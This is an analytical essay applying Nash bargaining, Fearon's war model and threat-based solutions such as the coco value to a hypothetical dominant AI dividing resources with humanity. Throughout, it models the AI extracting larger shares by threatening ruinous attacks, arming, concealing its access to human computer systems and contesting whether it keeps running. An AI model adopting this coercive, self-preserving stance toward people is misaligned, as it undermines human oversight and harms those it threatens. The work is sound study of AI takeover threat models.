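# Threat point or status quo: choosing the disagreement point when a dominant AI bargains with humans

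## What a disagreement point is and the two candidates for it

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how two parties divide something when a division takes effect only if both accept it. The theory applies to unions and employers bargaining over wages, states over territory, and buyers and sellers over a price. It can also describe a powerful AI system negotiating with humans over land, energy, computing hardware or anything else both sides want.

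When two parties have to divide a resource, there may be many divisions that both would accept. Which one a theory of bargaining selects depends largely on the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the two sides receive if bargaining fails. For a seller with another buyer waiting, the fallback is the other buyer's price. The fallback is harder to identify when one party could take by force what it cannot get by consent. Each side falls back on what it expects from fighting if failed talks lead to a fight, or on what it already has if they lead to nothing. These two fallbacks can be very different, and so can the settlements that follow from them.

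### The Nash bargaining problem

The standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a negotiation by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by some agreement, including an agreement to toss a coin between two divisions. Nash set the disagreement point at zero on both parties' scales. This loses no generality, because a scale of satisfaction has no natural zero and the theorist can put it anywhere.

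Nash then asked what conditions a reasonable settlement should meet. The parties should not settle on one outcome when another would make both of them better off. If their positions are interchangeable, they should do equally well. And if they would choose some agreement from a large menu, they should still choose it from a smaller menu that contains it, as long as the disagreement point stays where it was. The choice of units for measuring each party's satisfaction should make no difference either. Only one rule meets all of these conditions. Write d₁ and d₂ for the two fallbacks and u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs from an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

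(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

The proof starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and rescaling each party's payoffs so that the feasible point with the largest product of payoffs becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square, symmetric between the parties, with one edge along the line where payoffs total 2. In that square, (1, 1) is the solution by symmetry and the rule against waste. Shrinking the square to the feasible set removes only other options, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

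Nash's own example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which together are worth 12 units to him. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, which together are worth 6 units to him. In the solution, Bill trades everything except the box for everything of Jack's except the hat. Bill ends with goods worth 24 to him, and Jack with goods worth 11 to him. Their gains are 12 and 5, and the product of these, 60, is the largest that any bargain gives. The theory does not compare Bill's units with Jack's, so these numbers do not show that Bill gained more than Jack.

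The arithmetic is simpler when the parties divide a single resource worth 1 and each values its share in proportion to its size. The two gains then add up to a fixed amount, 1 − d₁ − d₂, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each party gets its fallback plus half of what remains:

u₁ = d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Crawford's (2013) lecture slides on bargaining, *Behavioural Economics*, describe the Nash solution as an extension of "equal gains over disagreement" to cases with less convenient shapes.

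A better fallback therefore brings a better deal. If two people are dividing $100 and each receives nothing if they fail to agree, they split it 50–50. If one of them also has an offer of $20 from someone else, good only if the talks collapse, she will refuse anything under $20. Only the other $80 is then open to division, and the split becomes 60–40. She gains $10 without taking up the offer, because she would lose less than her partner if the talks failed and so can hold out against terms that he would have to accept. Under the formula, she would gain just as much by taking a dollar off his fallback as by adding a dollar to her own.

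Crawford remarks that Nash did not make clear whether he meant his solution as a forecast or a recommendation. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns making offers and lose something by delaying. When both are equally patient and the loss from delay becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. This gives some support for reading the solution as a forecast of what rational bargainers would do. Neither Nash's result nor Rubinstein's determines the disagreement point. Nash took it as given, so a user of the theory has to find it in the facts of the case.

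### Threat point and status quo point

Nash restricted his 1950 model to situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill cannot seize Jack's pen, and Jack cannot burn Bill's book. If they fail to agree, each keeps the goods he brought. This fallback is a status quo point, a disagreement point that leaves each side with what it now holds. Nash (1953) dropped the restriction in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* and extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

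Political scientists who study war start from the opposite case, where either side can attack without the other's consent. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* treats war as a costly lottery in which the winner takes the whole prize and both sides pay for the fight. A side's war payoff is therefore its chance of winning times the prize, minus its cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30 in the talks. When failed talks lead to war, the disagreement point is the pair of war payoffs, which this report calls the "threat point".

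The players in that illustration are alike, so the Nash solution splits the money equally whether they fall back on $30 each or on nothing. The choice of disagreement point starts to matter when the parties' fallbacks differ, and it matters most when the party that is stronger in a fight also holds less.

The possibility of war does not by itself make the threat point the right choice, as Powell (1996) shows in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. In his model, two states bargain over territory they already occupy, one holding a share q and the other 1 − q. A state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make a counter-offer, or attack. Both states keep the benefit of their present shares while the talks go on, and they keep those shares indefinitely if they never agree and never fight. Failure to agree does not automatically lead to war, which starts only if one state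 decides to attack.

Authors use these terms inconsistently, so readers need to check what each author assumes will happen if talks fail. Many use "threat point" for any disagreement point, even one where nobody threatens anything, and some use "status quo" just as loosely. Others keep the terms apart. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, dropped Nash's symmetry condition and let the final allocation depend on the status quo and the threat point as two distinct inputs. As a result, their approach yields a class of solutions and no simple formula. Ray and Vohra (2024) subtract disagreement payoffs from what each party receives, as Nash did, but use the threats of coalitions only to limit which outcomes are acceptable.

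### Power asymmetry and prior boundaries

Let p be the AI's chance of winning a fight, and let c_A and c_H be the costs of fighting to the AI and to humans, as fractions of the whole resource. The AI's war payoff is p − c_A, and the humans' is 1 − p − c_H. Power asymmetry can come from a high chance of winning, a low cost of fighting, or both. If both sides are equally likely to win, costs of 0.01 to the AI and 0.4 to humans give war payoffs of 0.49 and 0.1. Even an AI with a 0.9 chance of winning has a war payoff of only 0.3 if its cost of fighting is 0.6.

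As Fearon points out, the costs express the harm of war relative to the value of the prize, so a side that sees little to gain from winning has a high cost even if it expects to suffer little physical damage. Two AI systems with identical weapons and exposure would have different values of c_A if one wanted the resource much more than the other did.

The status quo point needs an account of who holds what. A prior boundary is the territorial, bodily, digital or legal line between the parties' holdings before bargaining begins. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, an essay on gaps in game theory, the AI safety researcher Critch (2022) gives the examples of a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border. He observes that a fallback means little unless something protects it from what happens in the negotiation, and he proposes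 that existing boundaries could help to identify the disagreement point. He connects this to AI because he regards the danger of human extinction as largely a question of whether certain boundaries will hold, including those of the human body and mind.

### The running example

One set of numbers makes the two candidates easy to compare. An AI and humanity divide a resource worth 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
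|---|---|---|
| q | The AI's current share | 0.3 |
| 1 − q | The humans' current share | 0.7 |
| p | The AI's chance of winning a fight | 0.8 |
| c_A | Cost of fighting to the AI | 0.1 |
| c_H | Cost of fighting to humans | 0.1 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Both sides pay the same cost, so the whole asymmetry of power lies in the AI's better odds. The AI's war payoff is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The humans win one time in five, so theirs is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Together the war payoffs come to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is what a fight would destroy. (The figure 0.7 appears twice, as the humans' current share and as the AI's war payoff. This is a coincidence.)

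| Candidate disagreement point | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo point | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Threat point | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In this example, the AI now holds a share of 0.3 and humans hold 0.7, but in a fight the AI can expect 0.7 and humans 0.1. Bargaining could start from the present shares, which are the status quo, or from the expected results of a fight, which are the threat point. If it starts from the threat point, the prior boundary at 0.3 does not affect the calculation.

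The example makes several simplifying assumptions. It has two unified parties, whereas real humans belong to rival states and firms, and there may be many AI systems with different aims. Powell calls the restriction to two actors the most significant limit of his own model, because with more actors, a coalition might form to block one that was trying to dominate. The example also assumes that a fight ends in total victory or total defeat, that striking first gives no advantage, and that both sides know the odds and the costs. Finally, it assumes that the odds stay the same over time, which is doubtful because AI is improving quickly.

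Payoffs are linear in shares, so a tenth of the resource is worth the same to a party that has nothing as to a party that has nearly everything. A party with linear payoffs is indifferent between half the resource for certain and an even chance of all or nothing. This assumption is doubtful for humans at the low end, where the last tenth might be the food supply. It may be doubtful for an AI too. In a comment under Critch's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a different bargaining rule that relies on roughly linear payoffs. He objected that the stakes in the most important cases, such as superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the resources of the cosmos, are too large for linearity to hold.

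The last assumption is that there is one resource, which the parties can divide at any point. Fearon defends a similar assumption for states because cash payments, links to other issues, lotteries or taking turns can make almost any dispute divisible. He concedes that this is often harder in practice. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody considered having the two candidates alternate. Some possible disputes between humans and an AI are also hard to divide, such as whether a particular system keeps running. A division into tenths then has to represent a probability or compensation in some other form.

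## Working out the settlement when failure means a fight

If failed talks lead to a fight, the settlement depends on how the fight would go and what it would cost. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Estimate the AI's chance of winning, p, and the two costs of fighting, c_A and c_H.
2. Compute the war payoffs, p − c_A and 1 − p − c_H.
3. Find the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.
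4. Choose a point in that range.

In the running example, the AI will refuse any share below its war payoff of 0.7. Humans will refuse any share below their war payoff of 0.1, so they will let the AI have at most 0.9. The bargaining range therefore runs from 0.7 to 0.9, or from p − c_A to p + c_H in general. Its width is c_A + c_H, the total amount a fight would destroy, which is 0.2 here.

The odds determine where the range lies but not how wide it is. When p rises, the least the AI will accept and the most humans will concede rise by the same amount. In *Paradigm Shift*, an essay on how the theory of war has changed since the 1990s, Lake and Wan (2025) similarly conclude that a stronger state gets better terms, but that its strength does not make war more or less likely.

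### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Fearon argued that two rational states always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting, if war is costly and a few other conditions hold. Many scholars of war had assumed otherwise. A division that matches the odds, with p for the AI and 1 − p for humans, gives each side exactly what it would expect from a fight that cost nothing. A real fight costs something, so both prefer the division. Both would also accept a slightly different division, as long as the side made worse off by the change gave up less than its cost of fighting.

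A party can therefore have a lot to gain from war and still do better by negotiating. In the running example, fighting would raise the AI's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.7, but a settlement that gave it 0.8 would be better still.

Fearon's argument requires three assumptions besides the costs of fighting. First, there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, they can divide the resource finely enough to agree on a split inside the range. Third, neither side prefers a gamble for the whole resource to a certain share of the same average size. Parties who dislike risk have an even wider range, because they would give something up to avoid the gamble.

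The assumption about gambling is the hardest to check for an AI. Suppose its project needs nearly all of the resource, and it therefore values a share x at x⁴. Half the resource is then worth only a sixteenth as much to it as the whole. Winning everything is still worth 1, so its war payoff is still 0.7, but it now needs a share of about 0.91 to match that payoff. Humans will concede at most 0.9, so no division is acceptable to both sides. Fearon thinks that few state leaders have had such a taste for risk, since they normally want to keep their territory and power, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. This reasoning may not apply to an AI with other goals.

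The exact form of the fight seems to matter less. In *Bargaining in the shadow of conflict*, Kettering and Sanders (2023) take the disagreement point from a model of a contest over a resource such as land or water. They find that the puzzle of why anyone would fight a wasteful war arises across a broad family of winner-take-all conflicts.

An advantage to striking first also narrows the range of settlements that both sides would keep. Suppose the AI has a 0.9 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.7 chance if humans do. It will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and humans will refrain only if the AI's share is at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Only a share of exactly 0.8 meets both conditions, and with a larger advantage no share would. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to them. Fearon doubts that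 this has often caused wars by itself. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range and so make other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

### The Nash division

Any point in the range is better for both sides than fighting, so choosing one takes a further rule. The Nash solution gives each side its fallback plus half of the surplus. The fallbacks here are the war payoffs, and the surplus is c_A + c_H, the cost that a settlement avoids. In this Nash division, the AI's share is therefore

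(p − c_A) + (c_A + c_H) / 2 = p + (c_H − c_A) / 2.

The AI receives a share equal to its chance of winning, adjusted by half the difference in the two sides' costs of fighting. In the running example the costs are equal, so the AI gets 0.8 and humans get 0.2. Each side gets 0.1 more than it would by fighting, and the settlement is in the middle of the range.

Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, suggests an intuition for why the surplus is split evenly, which is that whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks break down and so has less reason to be tough. He adds that unequal bargaining strength can produce an uneven split. In the extreme case, one party can present the other with a finished decision. In one of Fearon's models, a state takes what it wants and leaves its rival to acquiesce or fight. It does best by taking p plus the rival's cost of fighting, which would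 give the AI 0.9. If humans could do the same to the AI, the AI would get 0.7. Social norms could also determine the settlement. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, looks for the norms that a society can most easily sustain when its members can pay to break them. These may be the Nash solution, an equal split of money or some other rule, depending on the cost of deviating.

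The formula does not include the AI's current share, q. In the running example, the boundary moves from 0.3 to 0.8, and humans give up five-sevenths of their share without a fight. The settlement would be the same if the AI had started with 0.1 or 0.6. The boundary stays where it is only if q is already 0.8, either by chance or because of an earlier bargain under the same odds and costs. If the AI held 0.9, the boundary would move in the humans' favour.

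A boundary can still improve the humans' terms indirectly, by lowering the AI's chance of winning or increasing what it would lose by fighting. A fortified border or a well-defended computer network may do this. A boundary that exists only in law or custom has no such effect unless breaking it would bring penalties or new enemies.

### How the odds and costs change the division

Raising p by 0.1 raises the AI's share by 0.1, because both ends of the range move. Raising one side's cost by 0.1 moves only one end, so the midpoint shifts by 0.05.

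| Case | p | c_A | c_H | Bargaining range | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Costlier fight for the AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier fight for humans | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Better odds and a much costlier fight for humans | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 |

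In the third case, the AI's war payoff is only 0.3, the same as its current share. It has no reason to start a fight, yet the formula doubles its share. This happens because the formula assumes that failed talks automatically lead to a fight. The war-option model drops that assumption.

In the last case, the formula gives the AI 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is more than the whole resource. The humans' war payoff is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so they would do better to hand over everything peacefully than to fight. The product of the two gains keeps rising as the AI's share grows, until the AI holds the whole resource. The Nash division therefore gives the AI everything. If humans had something else to offer, such as labour, the AI could bargain for the remaining 0.1 in that form.

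In general, the AI takes everything when c_H − c_A is at least 2(1 − p). The required difference shrinks as the AI becomes more dominant, from 0.4 at p = 0.8 to 0.1 at p = 0.95. The calculation assumes that humans could survive with nothing. If losing the whole resource would be as deadly as losing the war, they would have less to lose by fighting. Because the model measures costs relative to the prize, c_H would then be lower and the condition harder to meet.

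### Deriving bargaining power from the conflict

The Nash division uses the parties' strength to set each one's fallback, then splits the remaining surplus equally. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, find this inconsistent and argue that the strength that would decide a fight should also affect how the parties share the surplus. To work out how, they replace the disagreement point with a disagreement function, which gives the outcome of a fight for any stakes.

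In one example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven euros and leave two for the stronger sibling and one for the weaker. Any agreement must therefore give them at least two and one, so they can settle that much immediately and argue only about the other seven. A dispute over the seven would again waste part of the money and favour the stronger sibling, so they can settle a further portion in the same ratio. Repeating the argument divides the whole sum 2 to 1, or about 6.67 and 3.33 euros. The Nash solution would instead split the seven euros equally, giving the siblings 5.50 and 4.50.

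Esteban and Sákovics derive the settlement from a single condition, that it should not change if the parties strike out every option that one of them would reject in favour of conflict. The condition is mild when applied once, but each deletion leaves less to fight over, which changes the outcome of a fight and makes further options unacceptable. If conflict always leaves at least one party with a noticeable gain, the process ends at a single division.

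In the running example, a fight over the whole resource yields 0.7 for the AI and 0.1 for humans, and destroys 0.2. If losses scale with the stakes, a fight over the remaining 0.2 yields 0.14 and 0.02. The totals are then 0.84 and 0.12, and with further repetition they approach 0.875 and 0.125. Humans end up with an eighth of the resource, compared with a fifth under the Nash division. Their share is smaller than their chance of winning because equal costs take a larger fraction of the weaker side's expected winnings. A cost of 0.1 takes half of the 0.2 that humans would expect from a fight without costs, but only an eighth of the AI's 0.8. If the humans' cost rose to 0.2, their war payoff and their share would both be zero, while the Nash division would still give them 0.15.

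The result depends on losses shrinking with the stakes. In an example from Esteban and Sákovics, they shrink because each side chooses how much effort to put into a contest, and both try less hard when there is less to win. In some wars, losses don't shrink this way. If any fight does humans 0.1 of damage, fighting over the last 0.2 would gain them an expected 0.04, which is less than the damage, so they would do better to concede it.

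Each partial agreement must also hold if a fight breaks out over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes accept limits, such as sparing civilian targets. A fight in which the winner can take everything gives less reason to expect such restraint, and without it the step-by-step argument fails at the first step. Either way, their approach does not use q, so it protects the prior boundary no more than the Nash division does.

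### What happens when the parties can arm

So far the odds of winning have been fixed. If the parties can improve their odds by buying weapons, a threat point gives them a reason to do so even when both expect to settle, because a higher p brings a larger share. Arms spending also leaves less to divide. Skaperdas (2006) explains in *Bargaining Versus Fighting* that this spending changes both the disagreement point and the set of possible agreements.

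A simple contest shows how large the waste can be. Suppose each side's chance of winning is its share of all effective arms, and a unit of AI spending is four times as effective as a unit of human spending. The two sides would bear equal costs in a fight, so the Nash division gives the AI a share equal to its chance of winning, p. Each side keeps arming until another unit of spending would bring in less than it costs. Each ends up spending 0.16 of the resource's value, the AI's chance of winning is 0.8, and they settle at 0.8 and 0.2 as before. After paying for their weapons, the AI is left with 0.64 and humans with 0.04. Almost a third of the resource's value has gone on arms that nobody used. Humans would be worse off if they alone disarmed, because their share would fall to zero.

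How much the parties arm also depends on the rule they expect to use for the division. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied a model with two agents who each have secure land and a stock of labour, and who both claim a further piece of land. Each agent divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. The guns determine who would probably win a fight, and the agents then divide the contested land peacefully by a rule known in advance. The model compares three rules:

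- Split-the-surplus gives both agents the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice starts from each agent's ideal payoff, the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to settle, and has both give up the same amount from there.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain over the threat point.

When the agents are alike, they arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between. Each agent gets half the contested land under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much labour goes into guns, and both agents are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus. They arm more under rules that depend more directly on the threat point. Under split-the-surplus, an agent that makes a gun gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim, while both agents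 share the loss from a smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, a gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff and helps the owner only by lowering the other agent's. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that norms against making threats may help in the same way, by making arms less useful in negotiations.

They left the Nash solution out of their proof because it was hard to compare analytically, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace* extends the comparison to parties who can also trade. If the gains from trade are large, either split-the-surplus or equal sacrifice can support peace without arms, but Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. If the gains are small, every rule considered leads to arming.

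The ranking is of limited use for a dominant AI. Anbarci and colleagues proved it for identical agents, but found numerically that it can fail when the agents are very different, in which case no rule may be best for both. The three rules differ only because extra land is worth less to an agent that already has a lot of it. In the running example, payoffs are linear and all three rules give the AI 0.8, so switching between them would not reduce arming.

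If the settlement were based on current holdings, weapons would no longer help a party bargain for a larger share, though the parties might still want them for protection. In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) find that unarmed peace on these terms is possible but not assured. It depends on how destructive war is, how secure each side's output is and how the parties' initial resources compare.

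### Whether a war payoff is too uncertain to use

Humans have never fought a war against an advanced AI, and estimates of p could differ enormously. A critic might conclude that p is too speculative to base a deal on.

Uncertainty that both sides share does not change the calculation. If both think the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, both can use the average, 0.8. Different estimates, however, can rule out a settlement. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and humans put it at 0.5. The AI will not accept less than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and humans will not let it have more than 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so no division satisfies both. In general, a settlement is possible only if the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate by no more than c_A + c_H, so the two sides can disagree more and still settle when war would be more destructive.

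Fearon replies that such cases explain why bargaining fails and do not refute the model. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other does not. Sharing that information would let them find a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon argues that they do not share it because each side gains from exaggerating its strength and from hiding plans that would work less well if the enemy knew them.

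The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 fits this account. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. An AI that had found a way into its opponents' computer systems would be in a similar position, since demonstrating its access might prompt them to shut it out.

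Bargaining can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning. Suppose the AI can make a single demand and does not know whether damage from fighting would lower humans' payoff by 0.02 or 0.18, which it considers equally likely. Humans would accept a demand for 0.82 in either case. A demand for 0.98 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.7 to the AI, for an average of 0.84, so the AI does better on average by demanding 0.98 and risking war. Humans could announce that the damage would be small, but they would have the same reason to say so if it would be large. Fearon proves that in a game like this, announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoff do not change the demand or the risk of war.

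Fearon himself raises a weak point in his reply. If hidden military strength often caused wars, we would expect leaders to lower their estimates of their chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of this in the records of any international crisis. He suggests that people's limited ability to analyse complicated situations may explain more disagreements about who would win than secret information does. Lake and Wan likewise describe doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as the main challenge to the bargaining theory of war.

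The objection does limit how precise the answer can be. With equal costs, an analyst who knows only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 can conclude only that the AI's settlement share lies in the same range. But even 0.6 is twice the AI's current share of 0.3, so the prior boundary would move a long way in the AI's favour for any p in that range.

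## Deciding whether threats made for advantage should count

So far the parties have had only one way to fight, and its expected results fixed the disagreement point. A party with several ways to fight could choose among them to improve its position in the talks. In the 1953 version of Nash's theory, each side first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the sides then bargain from that point by the usual rule. A threat can improve a party's terms even if carrying it out would be bad for that party.

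### Choosing a threat for its effect on the bargain

The calculation is simplest when payoffs are transferable, meaning that one side can hand payoff to the other one for one, as with money. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set it out as follows. Let s be the largest total that the two sides can reach by cooperating, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. An equal split of the surplus gives side 1 a payoff of

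u₁ = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

and side 2 receives the rest of s. The threats do not change s, so they affect the settlement only through the difference between the two fallbacks. Each side therefore does best with the threat that maximises its own payoff minus the other's.

In the running example, s is 1. Suppose the AI can choose between the ordinary fight and a ruinous attack that would leave it with 0.5 and humans with −0.3.

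| What happens if talks fail | AI | Humans | Difference | AI's share in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep what they hold | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary fight | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ruinous attack | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The ruinous attack would leave the AI 0.2 worse off than the ordinary fight, but it would leave humans 0.4 worse off. The AI's payoff minus the humans' therefore grows by 0.2, and the AI's share rises by half of that. If the attack left the AI with only 0.2, the difference would be 0.5, and the AI would do better to threaten the ordinary fight.

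Humans can use the same method. Suppose the AI's only threat is the ordinary fight, but humans can arrange for any war to destroy power stations and data centres, leaving the AI with 0.2 and humans with nothing. Compared with the ordinary fight, humans would lose 0.1 and the AI 0.5, so the difference between their payoffs would fall to 0.2 and the AI's share to 0.6. When both sides have several threats, they are in effect playing a game over this difference, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved that such a game has a definite value, though the players may have to randomise to secure it.

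### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011) build on the same idea in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. To calculate their "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive, they split a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so their interests are identical. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed. A player's coco value is the best result available in the cooperative part plus the player's result from skilful play in the competitive part.

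Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Together they earn the most, $680, when the $3 vendor has the beach to himself, so the cooperative part is worth $340 to each. If they competed, both would go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Half of that difference, $100, is added to the $3 vendor's $340 and subtracted from the other's, which gives coco values of $440 and $240. The $3 vendor gets his $440 by earning $600 at the beach and paying his rival $160 to stay at the airport.

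The cooperative part is worth 0.5 each to the AI and the humans. The ruinous attack shifts 0.4 from the humans' share to the AI's, so the AI again gets 0.9 and the humans 0.1. With two players, transferable payoffs and full information, the coco value always equals Nash's solution. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) adds a direct formula, a set of axioms that only this value satisfies, and an extension to players with private information.

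The formula accounts for how much carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener. In one example, two players would get 2 each, but one of them can reduce the other's payoff to zero. If the threatener loses nothing by doing this, the coco value is 3 for the threatener and 1 for the victim. If the threatener would lose more than the victim, the threat is worthless and both stay at 2. An alternative method, which looks separately at how much each player can guarantee for itself, gives 3 and 1 in both cases, so it would reward a party for being able to ruin both sides.

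### Why the threat needs commitment

Once talks have failed, the AI gains nothing more from its threat of a ruinous attack, and it would prefer the ordinary fight, which is worth 0.7 to it instead of 0.5. If humans expect the AI to reconsider at that point, they can treat the threat as a bluff and bargain from the ordinary fight. Nash's theory excludes this by assuming that threats are binding. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg observes that carrying out a threat would usually harm the threatener or be irrational, so the threatener has to find a way to make it plausible.

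The ordinary fight does not have this problem. The AI expects 0.7 from fighting and holds only 0.3, so it would be willing to fight even if it had never threatened to. It needs commitment only for the last step, from 0.8 to 0.9.

Both sides may also try to commit themselves. Kalai and Kalai describe a man and a woman who are neighbours and share a lawn. Watering it is worth $1 to whoever does the work and $5 to the other, and the coco value is $3 each. Suppose the man's sprinkler is broken, so only the woman can water. He could refuse to discuss payment and walk away, expecting her to water anyway because she would still gain $1. But she could walk away first, after irrevocably instructing her gardener to water only if the man pays her $4. She would then get $5 and he would get $1. Kalai and Kalai present the coco value as a balance between such competing commitments, which an arbitrator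 could put into effect. They acknowledge that countries may have no arbitrator able to hold them to a deal. Humanity and a dominant AI would face the same problem, whether or not the AI could bind itself to a threat.

### Three meanings of "should count"

People who disagree about whether a threat should count may be answering different questions. Some may be predicting what the parties will agree to, some advising the threatened party on what it is rational to accept, and others judging what would be fair. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection may be acting predictably and sensibly even though the gang is treating him unfairly.

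In a forecast, a threat counts if the other side believes it and adjusts its demands. The ruinous attack belongs in the forecast if humans think the AI has bound itself to carry it out. Whether humans should give in and whether the resulting terms would be fair are separate questions.

### The case for refusing to give in

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that bargaining under a threat can leave the threatened player worse off than not bargaining and playing a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. In the paper's example, both players get 3 in equilibrium. One of them can instead take an action that lowers her own payoff to 2 and the other player's to −3. When this threat sets the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives her 4.75 and him 2.5.

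Treutlein objects to disagreement points based on threats because people often cannot credibly commit to acting against their own interests, and because rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. If they should refuse, a threatened party should measure its gains from an agreement against some other baseline.

A policy of refusal can deter a threat by lowering the AI's expected gain from making it. Suppose humans resolve to ignore the threat of the ruinous attack and to concede no more than 0.8, the AI's settlement share when the ordinary fight is the disagreement point. If the AI commits to the attack anyway, it gets 0.9 if humans give way and 0.5 if they don't. Without the commitment, it gets 0.8. Committing is therefore better for the AI only if it thinks humans are more than 75% likely to give way.

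The policy is dangerous for humans too. They get 0.1 by giving way. Refusing gets them 0.2 if it deters the AI but −0.3 if the AI commits anyway, so refusal is better for them only if the chance that it does so is below one in five. Refusing to respond to the ordinary fight would not help them, since the AI would rather fight than keep its present share.

Repeated dealings strengthen the case for refusal. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that someone who gives in to extortion encourages others to try it, so a demand for $10,000 may cost the victim far more than $10,000. A successful ordinary bargain has the opposite effect, because it attracts further offers of trade. A single settlement over the whole resource would give humans little reason to protect their reputation. Reputation would matter more if the AI could return with new demands or if other AI systems were watching.

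### Fallbacks that depend less on threats

If some threats don't count, the disagreement point must be chosen another way. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2022) looks for one because the coco value rewards people for inventing worse ways to hurt each other, even if nobody ever uses them. Under the coco value, a player who gains an option that she does not care about but that her opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500.

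Diffractor traces this to the axiom that extra options never reduce a player's value. Nash's derivation, as Treutlein sets it out, relies on a similar condition. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom on the grounds that without it, the neighbours with the shared lawn might each rush to break their own sprinkler first. Diffractor replies with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. If her car had a steering wheel, the other driver would demand that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves her worse off. It may make sense to yield to someone who has no alternative by chance, but that doesn't justify yielding to someone who chose a harmful option when others were available.

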